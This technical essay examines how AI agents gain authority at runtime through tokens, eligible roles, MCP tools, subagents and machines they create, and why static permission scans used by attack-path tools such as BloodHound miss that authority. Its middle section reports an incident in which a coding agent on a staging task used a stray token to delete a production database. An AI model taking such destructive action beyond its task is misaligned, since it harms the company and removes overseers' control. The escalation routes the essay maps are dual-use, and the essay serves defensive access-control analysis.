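# Static permission snapshots versus runtime-acquired authority in agent systems

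## Permissions, authority and what a snapshot records

Access control determines which people and programs may perform which operations on which files, databases and services. Organizations use attack-path tools to find out how far an intruder could get under those permissions. Such a tool reads the permissions in force at one moment and computes what each account could reach by using them in sequence. This method can miss access that an AI agent gains after the tool has read the permissions.

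Suppose a software company runs a maintenance agent. At 9:00 a.m., the security team scans the company's accounts and finds that the agent can administer a test server and nothing else of value. The scan covers only currently active roles, but the company also lets the agent activate a deployment role for two hours whenever a release is due. At 11:40 a.m., a release is due, so the agent activates the role and gains write access to the production database, which customers depend on. Nobody broke a rule or stole a password, and the scan result was correct when the team read it.

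### Agents, tools, tokens and subagents

An agent here is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that plan, call external functions, and read or change things outside the model. These functions are called tools, and examples include database queries, command-line programs, browsers and payment services. The model produces a structured request, and a host program executes it and returns the result, which may change the model's next step. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

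Those repositories hold tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that agents use to find and call external tools. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an agent's host requests a server's list of tools, and the model can then choose tools from the list and call them. The list may change over time. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times the figure at the start of the year.

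A token is a string of characters that a program sends with a request so that a service will accept the request. Many tokens list the operations they allow and when they expire. Usually, anyone who holds a token can use it, as with a hotel key card.

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Built-in subagents inherit the parent conversation's permissions but lack some of its tools. A custom subagent inherits every tool if its author leaves the tool list blank.

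### Permission and authority

The distinction between permissions and authority is central to this subject and comes from *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003). *Paradigm Regained* defines permissions as what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority includes all the effects a program can cause, whether through its own permissions or through other programs that it may legitimately deal with.

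Miller and Shapiro's example uses a Unix password file. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not, but Alice also has permission to send Bob messages, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob can now learn everything in the file, although a list of its permitted readers would include Alice and not him. In their terms, Alice is acting as Bob's proxy, and Bob has authority to read the file without permission to do so. His authority depends both on the permissions that let Alice read the file and message him, and on Alice's behavior. If she stops forwarding the text, Bob loses his authority even though no permission has changed.

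In August 2026, Alan Karp gave a more everyday example in reply to Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list post that proposed new names for both concepts. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a home page. Anyone who requests the page can see the file's contents, but someone who looked only at permissions might think the file was a good place for secrets. Karp added that your authority changes when the program you call changes its behavior, even if your permission to call it does not. A record of permissions can therefore be up to date and still mislead readers about authority. This matters more with agents than with web servers because an agent's behavior can change with the text it has just read.

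*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) has since defined both terms formally in a small model programming language, but the informal definitions are enough to explain what a snapshot is. Miller and Shapiro use the phrase "protection state" for the arrangement of permissions "at some instant in time". A snapshot is a program's record of that state, and it omits whatever the program fails to collect. The current protection state alone determines whether Bob has permission to read the file now, but whether he will ever get it also depends on the behavior of everyone who might grant it to him. Nobody can predict that behavior in general, though an analyst can sometimes prove that Bob will never get permission.

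Good security practice can widen the gap between permission and authority. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer, after an incident, a list of everyone with permission to access the compromised object. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use an object called Carol temporarily. She gives him a small forwarding program that passes his messages to Carol and that she can switch off. Bob has permission to access only the forwarder, so he doesn't appear on the officer's list for Carol, even though he can use Carol through it.

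Companies now build the same arrangement with agents. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an employee who is allowed to use an agent that a colleague built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent connects to other services with the colleague's credentials, which give access to sensitive cloud resources. The employee has no permissions on those resources but can reach them through the agent. Each setting looks reasonable to whoever reviews it, because the employee is allowed to use the agent, the colleague needs the cloud access, and the colleague set up the connection on purpose.

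### How an attack-path tool works

Shamir works for SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, a tool that finds attack paths by chaining together permissions in Microsoft directories and, more recently, on other platforms. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) traces the older idea of an attack graph to work by Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik and by Sheyner and colleagues, who instead chained together network settings and software exploits.

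Wiz's *BloodHound Community Edition Tutorial* explains that programs called collectors query the directory and the machines in it for users, groups, computers, permissions and login sessions, then write the results to files that a graph database loads. Users, groups, machines and other resources become nodes, and the relationships between them become edges. Every edge points one way, in the direction of access or attack. SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Graph Theory* gives the example of group membership, where the edge runs from the user to the group because a member gains the group's privileges but the group gains no control over its members.

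Path search follows an edge only if whoever controls its start can gain enough control of its end to use the edges that lead on from there. In the example from SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges*, a service desk has permission to reset an employee's password without knowing the old one. An attacker who controls the service desk can therefore reset the password, log in as the employee and use the employee's privileges. Some permissions are dangerous only in pairs. For instance, two separate rights to request changes from a Windows domain together let their holder copy its password data. BloodHound derives a single edge from the pair, which path search can follow.

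The tool then searches the graph for chains of edges. It can search backward from a valuable asset and count the accounts that have a path to it, which SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* calls exposure. It can also search forward and count what an attacker could compromise, which is called impact. According to SpecterOps, each edge also has a last-seen property, so an analyst can tell how old an observation is.

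Control is a narrower idea than authority, and Bob has authority without control because he benefits from something Alice does but does not control her. An attack-path graph will include him only if its designers represent her behavior as an edge, which SpecterOps has started to do for agents. The extension that Shamir describes adds an edge from an agent to the identity it acts as, but only where the collector can confirm that the agent uses credentials other than the caller's. It leaves out several other relationships, such as who shares a connection with whom, because the collector cannot yet establish them reliably. These restrictions keep false paths out of the graph but also exclude some real ones.

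### A small graph worked by hand

The maintenance agent's company can be modeled as a graph with five nodes: the agent, a group of staging operators, the staging server, the deployment role and the production database. The graph has three edges at 9:00 and four at 11:40.

| Edge | Meaning | 9:00 | 11:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent → staging operators | membership | yes | yes |
| staging operators → staging server | administrator rights | yes | yes |
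| deployment role → production database | write access | yes | yes |
| agent → deployment role | active assignment | no | yes |

We can find every node the agent can reach by starting with a set that contains only the agent. Each round adds every node that has an edge from a node already in the set, and the process stops when a round adds nothing. If E is the set of edges, then R₀ = {agent} and Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {y | (x → y) ∈ E for some x ∈ Rₖ}.

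On the 9:00 graph, round one adds the staging operators, round two adds the staging server, and round three adds nothing. The reachable set has three members and excludes the production database. On the 11:40 graph, round one adds the staging operators and the deployment role, and round two adds the staging server and the production database, so the reachable set contains all five nodes.

The morning's snapshot already held the edge from the deployment role to the production database, but the agent could not reach the deployment role until one new edge appeared. Adding an edge can enlarge the reachable set but never shrink it. A snapshot that lacks an existing edge may therefore make the computed set too small and falsely reassure the security team, while one that keeps an expired edge may make the set too large and cause a false alarm. Authority that an agent acquires at runtime produces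 the first kind of error until someone scans again.

### Three questions about one agent

"Is this agent dangerous?" can be a question about at least three things: what the agent is permitted to do now, what it could become able to do, and what it will do. A real incident shows how much the answers can differ.

In April 2026 a coding agent was working in the staging environment of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent encountered a credential mismatch, searched the code, found a token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. The volume held the production database. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes.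 The deletion took nine seconds. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* that Railway later recovered the data and changed its rules on deletion.

A snapshot is best at showing what an agent may do now, within the limits of what its collector covers. Railway's system accepted the call, so in the access-control sense the holder of that token was allowed to delete the volume. A scan would have reported the danger only if the collector had read the file, recognized the token and identified its permissions. Permission records also cannot settle whether an agent has delegated authority for a particular request. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can lack that authority even when it holds a valid token. PocketOS had given the agent a routine task in staging, and nobody had asked it to delete anything in production.

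It is harder to determine what an agent could later become able to do. Access-control theorists call one version of this problem the safety question, which is whether a given subject can ever obtain a given right. A snapshot gives part of the answer, because some of the edges used in path search represent the power to change who has access, such as by resetting a password or adding a member to a group. Path search cannot follow edges that the collector left out, or reach a tool or cloud resource that does not exist yet. Reviewers can also overlook indirect powers when they check permissions one at a time. Parisel gives the example of an agent that cannot access sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it.

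A snapshot's reachable set shows what an agent could do, but it is a poor predictor of what the agent will do, because that depends on how the agent chooses to carry out its task. In Miller and Shapiro's example, the Unix copy command runs with all of its user's file access because it has to be able to open any file the user might name. It could overwrite thousands of files, but the command line shows which one it will write to. An agent has the same surplus of access, but its instructions leave the method open. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the permissions a task requires are therefore not fixed, since two plans may both complete the task while one exposes much more data. Nobody could have predicted from PocketOS's permissions that a credential error in staging would end in a deletion.

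### Four answers

The software company's security team wants to know at nine o'clock what access the agent will have at 11:40, or at least to keep that access from doing harm. Researchers and vendors offer four approaches.

One option is to include rights to acquire in the snapshot. A right to acquire is a permission whose use yields further permissions, such as the agent's right to activate the deployment role. If the collector records that right as an edge, the production database appears in the agent's reachable set at nine.

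Another option is to recompute the graph as it changes. The company's systems report each activated role, new token or added tool as it happens, and the analysis tool repeats its search, so the new path appears at 11:40 or soon after.

The team could instead use the rules by which permissions can change to compute a set that contains everything the agent could ever obtain. This set would also include some things the agent could not obtain.

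The remaining approach is to enforce a limit while the agent runs. A component outside the agent's control checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that exceeds the limit, whatever permissions the agent has acquired by then.

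## How agents gain authority in the middle of a task

Which of these approaches can work depends on how an agent gains new access and how much anyone could have known about that access beforehand. For example, another of the company's agents prepares software releases. At 09:00 it can read the code repository. It is also allowed to obtain a deploy token that lasts 15 minutes, activate a production role for which it is eligible, install tools from a registry, and start subagents. By 09:20 it has done all four.

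An analyst with the 09:00 records could have predicted some of the results. If a policy lets the agent request a deploy token, and the records show what deploy tokens permit, the analyst can work out what the agent will be able to do with one. This latent authority follows from rights already on record. Novel authority depends on something not yet known, such as the functions of a tool the agent has not found, or the identity a cloud provider will attach to a machine that does not exist yet.

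A gain in authority is latent if the snapshot and the rules for changing permissions are enough to derive a sequence of allowed steps that ends with the agent holding that authority. It is novel if every such derivation needs a fact that neither the snapshot nor the rules contain. The label therefore depends partly on what the snapshot's collector reads. For example, PocketOS's agent gained access from a stray token. That access was latent only if a collector had already found and identified the token, and was otherwise novel.

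### Exchanging an identity for a short-lived token

Storing permanent passwords where a program can read them is risky because a thief may be able to read them too. Many organizations instead let a program prove its identity and exchange that proof for a token when it needs one. The release agent might present a signed statement from the platform that runs it. A token service checks the signature, looks up which tokens that identity may have, and returns one that permits deployment to a particular service for 15 minutes.

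Before a token exchange, the token service already holds a policy that lists the identities it trusts and the tokens each may request. An administrator approved that policy, perhaps months earlier, and the service applies it automatically, without anyone approving the individual request. After the exchange, the agent has a new token in memory that may not appear in any directory. When the token expires, the agent can usually request another straight away, so the short lifetime restricts a thief much more than it restricts the agent.

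Short lifetimes also make live tokens hard to catch in a scan. If the agent uses one 15-minute token a day, a scan at a random moment has about a 1% chance of catching it (15 minutes out of 1,440), so a collector that looks only for live tokens will nearly always miss the gain in authority. The policy is there all day, and a collector that reads it and the permissions behind it can treat the gain as latent.

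In Claude Code, users can configure a command that generates credentials for an MCP server, an approach Anthropic suggests for short-lived tokens and internal sign-on systems. Claude Code runs the command each time it connects to the server. If the server rejects a tool call with status 401 or 403, the standard HTTP codes for missing and insufficient authorization, Claude Code runs the command again, reconnects with the new credentials and retries the call once. The configuration file shows the command but not what the credentials will permit, which depends on the command and any service it contacts.

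### Widening a token's scope in MCP

An agent may discover halfway through a task that its token lacks the permissions it needs. Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that agents' tasks can run for a long time across several systems and need more privileges as new information turns up. MCP handles this through a procedure called step-up authorization, which the protocol version released on 28 July clarifies (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

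The rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*. They are optional, and they cover servers that the agent reaches over the web. A server that runs as a local process should take its credentials from its environment instead. Tokens carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read", and an authorization server issues them, after consulting the user if necessary. The client is the part of the agent's host program that talks to MCP servers, and it sends the token with every request. Suppose an agent that can read files now tries to write one:

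1. The MCP server refuses the call with status 403 and the error code "insufficient_scope", and lists the scopes that the operation needs.
2. The client combines those scopes with the ones it has requested before.
3. The client requests a new token with the combined set, and the user may have to consent in a browser.
4. The client repeats the original call with the new token. If a few attempts fail, it treats the refusal as permanent.

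A client that acts for a user should attempt this procedure, but one that acts on its own behalf may either attempt it or give up. The second kind of client has no user to consent, so the outcome depends on the authorization server's policy.

The second step affects whether an agent's authority can only grow. After a refusal, the client's next request combines the scopes it last requested with those listed in the refusal, so its requests never shrink. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "SHOULD" for this rule, which in technical standards means that clients are advised to follow it but may depart from it for good reason. The Model Context Protocol draft current at the end of October 2026 had the same wording.

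Even a client that follows the rule can lose authority, because Qₙ is only what it requests. The authorization server may grant a subset, the user may decline, and tokens expire. The rule also counts scopes that the client requested but did not receive, so a scope that the authorization server once withheld will appear again in every later request.

An earlier fault shows what can happen when clients don't combine scopes. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes testing a server made by his employer, WunderGraph, with an example client from the official TypeScript development kit. The client could read employee records, but when it tried to update one, the server's refusal listed only the write scope. The kit then requested a token with only that scope and lost the read scope. The next read failed and the kit swapped the scopes back. Because the agent never held both scopes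 at once, this cycle repeated endlessly, and the browser kept opening to ask for consent.

At the time, servers were supposed to repeat a client's existing scopes in each refusal. Soormally proposed that clients track their accumulated scopes instead, and the July text specifies this.

A server's published list of supported scopes may not show whether a wider scope is latent or novel, because the list is meant to cover only basic functions. A refusal may include scopes that are not on the list, and the server may determine which ones are needed from the details of the request. The server can include only the scopes the operation needs, add related scopes that clients often use together, or add any it expects the client to need soon. MCP's security guidance recommends including the related scopes to save users from repeated prompts. One refused write can therefore lead to a token that permits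 much more than that write. A collector with access to the authorization server's policy would do better to read that than the published list.

An agent often cannot gain wider authority until a person acts. When a call needs a scope that has not been granted, Claude Code fails the call, reports the missing scope and marks the server as needing authentication. If a user has pinned the scopes that Claude Code requests, signing in again does not grant the missing scope until someone adds it to the pinned list. Unattended runs cannot perform the browser sign-in.

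In February, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the coding editor Cursor showed the insufficient-scope error but offered no way to widen consent except by logging out and starting again. Someone who replied had trouble finding a server that used scopes in this way, because all the ones they used granted the permissions of the user's account. An agent on a server that grants account permissions receives all its authority at the first connection, so a snapshot that records the connection and the account's permissions already covers that authority.

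This authority can outlast the access token's expiry date because the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the client obtain new access tokens without involving the user. If the authorization server advertises this option, Claude Code requests it even when the user has pinned the other scopes. Removing a server from Claude Code deletes the stored tokens but does not revoke them, so a copy elsewhere could still work.

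### Activating an eligible role

The records for an eligible role are usually much fuller. Before activation, the access-control system lists who is eligible, what the role permits, how long an activation may last and whether someone must approve it. Activation adds a temporary assignment with start and end times.

Depending on the settings, the system approves the request automatically or sends it to a named person, who typically sees the role, the requested duration and a stated reason. If an agent makes the request, it may also have written the reason. An analyst cannot know at 09:00 whether the approver will agree, but can work out what the agent would gain from approval. The gain is therefore latent, provided the collector records eligibility as well as active assignments and nobody edits the role in the meantime.

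The role assignment ends at the set time or when someone deactivates it. Some services check a token's signature and expiry date but not whether the role behind it is still active, so a token the agent obtained just before the role ended may keep working until it expires.

### Adding a tool, or receiving one

Before an agent installs a tool, the records may show which MCP servers it already uses and which registry it may install from. After installation, the client also has the new server's list of tools, with a name, description and input format for each, but this list does not establish what the tools actually do. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat a server's annotations about its tools' behavior as untrusted unless they trust the server. A local server runs with the same privileges as the client, so installing one may let its developer's code do whatever the client can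 do. A remote server may hold its own credentials, and the agent can then use the server to do things the agent has no direct permission to do.

The person who approves a new server may not be the person running the agent. Claude Code asks for approval in interactive sessions before it uses servers listed in a project's shared configuration file. In unattended runs it cannot show the prompt, so it loads the servers unless a setting blocks them. Anyone who can change that file in the repository can therefore influence which tools the next unattended run receives.

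Servers can also change their tools after approval. In an example from Model Context Protocol's official Python development kit, an agent's call to a tool named enable_reports adds a second tool, sprint_report, to the server. Since the July release, a server's tool list may vary with the caller's authorization but not between connections. One agent's call to enable_reports could therefore give sprint_report to other agents on the same server. The example seems to conflict with another part of the same rule, under which a list must not vary as a side effect of other requests on the connection. The rule is best read as a ban on private lists for individual connections, which is how the Model Context Protocol changelog describes the change.

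A client receives notice of a new tool only if it has subscribed. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client opens a long-lived connection and lists the types of change to be notified about, and the server must not send notices of any other type. When the tool list changes, a server that supports notices should send one. The notice indicates only that the list has changed, so the client has to fetch the new list to get the details.

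Each list also comes with an estimate of how long it will stay current. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, proposed the estimate partly because many clients and servers struggle to keep long-lived connections open. The estimate is only a hint, and the server may change the list sooner. If the estimate is five minutes and the server adds a tool after two, a client without a subscription may use the old list for another three minutes. The client may use the old list even longer, because it is supposed to check the list's age when it next needs the list, rather than fetch new copies on a timer.

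Only some clients act on the notices. Claude Code fetches the new list when a notice arrives and keeps the old one if the fetch fails. It reopens a subscription that closes, but if a connection has closed and reopened five times in an hour, it waits about six hours before trying again. Cursor's command-line program ignored the notices until the user restarted it, according to a user's report on Cursor's forum, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*. According to the same report, Claude Code also had this fault, but Anthropic has probably fixed it, since its current documentation describes the refresh in detail.

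As of May 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a list that contributors maintain, listed only four of its first 16 clients as supporting change notices of any kind. The entries are short and may be out of date, but they suggest that many agents did not learn of new tools as they appeared.

A client that ignores the notices does not limit the agent's permissions, because the server can accept calls to a new tool as soon as it adds it, even if the tool is not yet in the list given to the agent's model. The server also does not have to send a notice when it changes what an existing tool does but keeps the same name and description. The list can also depend on the token sent with the request, so if the security team's collector uses its own token, it may receive a different list from the agent's.

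New tools are usually novel authority. An organization can make them latent authority by allowing only versions it has examined, but it then loses some of the convenience of a registry. The agent keeps a tool until the server withdraws it or someone disables the server, and neither happens on a set date.

### Starting a subagent

Before an agent starts a subagent, the records may already include the right to start one and a file that defines its instructions and tools. Starting the subagent adds a running program that can act at the same time as its parent. The parent usually decides to start it, though a user sometimes has to approve. The subagent ends when it finishes its task or someone stops it, but anything it has created remains.

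If a parent agent with permissions P gives its subagent a subset of P, the subagent starts with no permission that the parent lacked. This is called attenuation, and it makes the subagent's starting permissions latent. The subagent's permissions might later extend beyond P, because it can gain more through some of the same mechanisms as its parent, including requesting tokens and connecting to new tools.

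A subagent can also start with more authority than its parent has. Anthropic's documentation mentions agent files that define their own MCP server. If the parent lacks that server's tools, it gains authority by starting the subagent, because it can now instruct a program that has them. A collector could read the server's address from the file at 09:00, but it would have to contact the server to learn which tools it offers.

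Expiry can also become harder to track. A subagent that borrows its parent's token loses access when that token expires, but one that has exchanged its own identity for a token may keep its access after the parent has lost access.

### Creating an account, credential or machine

An agent with the right to create accounts, credentials or cloud machines can add nodes to the attack-path graph as well as edges. A scan run before the agent creates an object can list the right to create it, but not the object itself, which has its own permissions. The provider's system checks that the agent has the right to create the object, but unless the organization has added a separate check, nobody reviews the object before the agent can use it.

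The access keys, accounts and machines that an agent creates often outlast the permission it used to create them. For example, an agent might activate a role for an hour and use it to create an access key with no expiry date. The key still works after the hour is over. An account lasts until someone disables it, and a machine until someone deletes it.

Cloud machines are a special case because providers can attach an identity to them. Software on the machine, including an agent that controls it, can then request tokens for that identity from a local service without a password. If the agent's request specifies an identity whose permissions are in the snapshot, the gain is latent. If the request leaves the identity out and the provider applies a default, the gain is novel unless an analyst knows both what the default is and what it permits.

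MCP servers create smaller objects in a similar way. A tool may open a browser window or a database transaction and return a handle, a string that the agent includes in later calls. Handles outlast the connection. In the specification's example, shopping baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity. If the server authenticates its callers, a handle should work only for those authorized to use the object. Otherwise, anyone with the string can use the object, including a subagent that has read the string in its instructions.

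### The release agent at 09:20

The release agent gets its first deploy token at 09:02. At 09:06 an engineer approves its request for the production role, which it may hold for an hour. At 09:08 it installs a tool for writing release notes, and the tool's server turns out to also offer a function that emails customers. At 09:12 the agent starts two subagents to run tests and gives them read access to the repository. At 09:15 it uses the production role to create a test machine without specifying an identity, and the provider attaches a default one that can read all the company's cloud storage. At 09:16, a minute before the deploy token expires, the agent gets another.

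| Item | 09:00 snapshot | Held at 09:20 | Ends | Latent or novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | read access | read access | when someone revokes it | no gain |
| Deploy token | right to request one | second token | 09:31 | latent |
| Production role | eligible | active | 10:06 | latent |
| Release-notes server | right to install from the registry | two functions, one of which emails customers | when someone removes the server | novel |
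| Subagents | right to start them | two, with read access to the repository | when the tests finish | latent |
| Test machine | production role may create machines | control of the machine and its default identity | when someone deletes the machine | novel |

The table assumes a snapshot that includes the agent's rights to acquire more permissions. A snapshot of only active permissions would show just its access to the repository. From the fuller snapshot, an analyst could work out at 09:00 that the agent might deploy software, use the production role and start subagents. The analyst could also see that it might install a tool or create a machine, but not that these steps would let it email customers or read the company's storage. If the snapshot had also recorded the provider's default identity and its permissions, the access to storage would have been latent too.

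The agent reached the machine's identity through the production role, so latent authority can lead to novel authority, which can remain after the latent authority expires. By 10:06 the second deploy token and the production role have both expired, and a new scan of the agent's own role assignments would match the one from 09:00. But if the test machine still exists and the agent can still log in to it, the agent can still read all the company's cloud storage.

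## The case for a snapshot that records rights to acquire

Most of the authority the release agent gained between 09:00 and 09:20 was latent. A collector that reads only active permissions misses it, but a collector can also read eligibility records and token policies.

The argument for keeping the snapshot is that it can be widened to include rights to acquire access. If the collector records who may activate a role, request a token, approve a request or create an account, the 09:00 graph shows the access an agent could gain later as paths. The security team can then close a path before anyone uses it, for instance by ending an eligibility that nobody needs. Attack-path tools already map some older kinds of access this way, such as a service desk's right to reset passwords.

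### Eligible roles and approvers in BloodHound

Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, manages eligible roles through its Privileged Identity Management feature. Companies commonly use this feature for the powerful Global Administrator role, according to Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings Part 3* (2026).

BloodHound has recorded this eligibility since version 7.6.0. Its AZRoleEligible edge runs from a user or group to a role they may activate. According to SpecterOps' *AZRoleEligible*, there is also an AZHasRole edge while the role is active, so an analyst can distinguish an eligible role from an active one. *IS_ROLE_ELIGIBLE*, by the security firm Bishop Fox, documents an equivalent edge that also stores when the eligibility starts and whether it expires. Its examples of eligible identities include service principals, the accounts that software uses.

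A second new edge, AZRoleApprover, runs from a person who may approve a role's activation to that role. According to SpecterOps' *AZRoleApprover*, an attacker who takes over an approver's account could gain more privileges by approving the activation or assignment of a role. BloodHound derives this edge from the role's policy after loading the collected data.

Version 7.6.0 also changed which identities BloodHound treats as critical. Its default top category, Tier Zero, includes the Global Administrator role, whose holders can do almost anything in the organization's Entra environment. SpecterOps announced that identities eligible for a Tier Zero role now belong to Tier Zero themselves, and that the commercial edition displays the attack paths leading to them. Suppose a help-desk worker can reset the password of an engineer who is eligible for Global Administrator but hasn't activated it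 for months. A scan of active permissions would show that the worker can reach an ordinary account, but the new rule counts this as a path to Tier Zero.

The rule does not help with lesser roles, such as the release agent's production role. It is also unclear whether BloodHound's ordinary path search continues through an eligibility edge. The lists of Azure edges in SpecterOps' documentation include AZHasRole as an edge that path search follows, but they omit AZRoleEligible and AZRoleApprover. An analyst can still write a query that names the eligibility edge. A team that relies on the standard search should check that it follows this edge, because collecting a right to acquire is of little use if the search ignores it.

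### Agents that act as someone else, and their blueprints

SpecterOps extended BloodHound to Microsoft's agent platforms in July 2026, and *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) describes the extension as a preview. BloodHound's AZAgent_ActsAs edge links an agent to the identity it acts as. This connection exists whether or not anyone is using the agent, so a scan can find it without catching a live session.

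The edge also exposes risks beyond an employee using a colleague's access. Shamir describes public agents that require no sign-in but use their maker's credentials for outgoing requests. Anyone with the link may then be able to reach the maker's resources. Someone with permission to edit an agent may have even more power, since they can rewrite its instructions while it continues to act under someone else's identity.

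An agent identity blueprint is a template from which an organization creates agent identities of one kind. The extension adds a node for each blueprint, with a path to all its child identities and then to their roles and cloud resources. It does this because, as Datadog Security Labs explains, whoever controls the blueprint controls every agent identity associated with it. If a company has created 40 agents from one blueprint and each can reach a different database, an attacker who takes over the blueprint can reach all 40 databases. Someone reviewing the agents one at a time could easily miss this.

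### Iterating until nothing changes

One right to acquire may lead to another, so the analysis has to follow chains of these rights. In *TAC*, Hu and Khurshid (2023) describe a tool that follows such chains in Amazon Web Services (AWS). The details here come from a 2026 revision of the paper.

TAC models access as permissions that flow between entities such as users, groups, roles and machines. Each possible flow is either on or off. If a user belongs to a group, the flow from group to user is on, and the user receives the group's permissions. Attack-path edges run in the opposite direction, in this case from the user to the group.

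To find out which permissions can switch on which flows, the researchers reviewed the documentation for more than 14,000 AWS operations and grouped the relevant ones into 219 templates. Each template lists a kind of source, a kind of recipient and the operations that can switch on a flow between them. In one template, for example, adding a user to a group can switch on a flow from the group to the user.

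The computation alternates between two steps. In the first, permissions spread along every flow that is on. If A(x) is the set of permissions that entity x holds, each entity y receives

A′(y) = A(y) ∪ ⋃ {A(x) | the flow from x to y is on}.

TAC repeats this until it reaches a fixed point, where no entity's set grows. In the second step, TAC looks for a permission the suspected entity holds that can switch on another flow. It then switches on that flow and spreads permissions again. TAC reports an escalation if the entity can obtain a chosen target permission this way.

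The paper's running example is based on the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed the records of more than 100 million customers. The attacker controlled a cloud machine running under a role that had no access to the stored data but had permission to assume a second role that did. In the first step, the machine receives the permission to assume the second role. In the second, TAC enables the flow from the second role to the machine based on that permission, which gives the machine access to the data.

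The process must end because there are finitely many permissions and flows, and the computation never removes any. With m entities and n permissions, the sets can grow at most m × n times. On the largest real configuration tested, with 251 entities and 2,826 permissions, TAC finished within 40 seconds.

Hu and Khurshid tested TAC on 533 configurations: 500 synthetic, 31 from a public benchmark and two from real companies. TAC found the escalation in all 533. Three existing tools missed between 12% and 26% of the synthetic cases, and all three missed both real ones. This is good evidence that TAC can follow long chains of latent authority. The tests provide little evidence about novel authority, because they used documented AWS operations, which the templates were designed to cover. The researchers expect to need new templates as AWS adds services.

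### The release agent's reachable set

The same iteration works on the release agent's attack-path graph. At 09:00, a graph of active permissions has one edge from the agent, which leads to the repository, so the reachable set is {agent, repository}.

The graph now needs edges for the agent's right to request a deploy token and its eligibility for the production role. It also needs an edge from the deploy token to the service that the token lets its holder update. We assume for now that the engineer will approve the production role.

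| Round | Rights used | Added to the reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read the repository, request a token, activate the role | repository, deploy token, production role |
| 2 | deploy with the token | deployed service |
| 3 | none left that lead to a new node | nothing |

Before the agent has done anything, the reachable set grows from two members to five: {agent, repository, deploy token, production role, deployed service}. The three extra members come from records that already existed at 09:00, and they include the two acquisitions that gave the agent direct power over live systems.

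The set still excludes the subagents, the release-notes tool and the test machine, because none of them exists at 09:00. It also includes the production role, although nobody has given the approval that role requires.

### Edges that depend on someone's approval

An ordinary edge to the production role overstates the agent's power because the agent cannot activate the role alone, but omitting the edge understates it because the engineer may well agree, and did at 09:06.

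A similar problem arises with ordinary access policies in AWS, which may allow an action only from certain network addresses or only after the user has signed in with a second factor. Such a condition is neither true nor false until someone makes a request. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) introduces a free collector that marks these conditions as unknown and resolves them in the attacker's favor, keeping any permission it cannot rule out and ignoring any prohibition it cannot confirm. It also stores the conditions on the edge so that an analyst can see what an attacker would still have to satisfy.

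BloodHound's rule for eligible identities, as announced, also makes no exception for Tier Zero roles that require approval. According to SpecterOps, activation can also require a second factor, a written justification or a ticket number. Some of these conditions restrict an agent much more than others. A language model can always write a justification, but a second-factor prompt on somebody's phone may stop an unattended agent completely.

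Approval has one feature that a network address lacks, which is that the snapshot can name the people who may give it. The graph can use those names if an edge may start from a set of nodes. Let S → y mean that whoever controls every node in S can gain y. The earlier formula for reachable sets becomes

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {y | (S → y) ∈ E and S ⊆ Rₖ}.

An ordinary edge is one where S has one member. The edge to the production role is now {agent, engineer} → production role. An attacker who controls only the agent starts with R₀ = {agent} and never gets the role, so the reachable set shrinks to {agent, repository, deploy token, deployed service}. An attacker who has also taken over the engineer's account starts with both and gets the role in round one.

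This calculation covers a stolen account but not an honest engineer who approves a request. For that case, the team can run the calculation once with every approval withheld and once with every approval given. The difference between the two results is the authority that depends on people's decisions. This difference would also be useful to the people who make those decisions. The release agent's engineer saw a request for a one-hour role, and the second result could have shown her what other authority the role led to.

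TAC's definition doesn't cover such an approval because it counts only the steps an entity can take with its own permissions. A user of TAC would therefore have to decide in advance whether to treat the role as available.

### Nodes for things that do not exist yet

A collector running at 09:00 cannot record the test machine that the agent will create at 09:15. But a graph can contain a node for a type of thing, such as "any machine created with the production role", with edges to whatever such a machine could reach.

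Administrators already write rules about types of identity. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) points out that a policy that trusts an AWS account may in practice trust every identity in it, including those created later. A node for "any identity in this account" can therefore have an accurate edge to the trusting role before any such identity exists.

AWSHound represents one kind of future object without adding a node for it. An identity with permission to create roles, attach policies to them and assume them can create a role that trusts that identity, give the role administrator rights and then assume it. None of the three permissions is enough alone, so AWSHound combines them into one edge, AWS_CanCreateAndAssumeAdminRole, which points to the whole account. The edge is accurate before the role exists because the creator chooses the role's permissions, and an analyst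 knows that the most dangerous choice is administrator rights.

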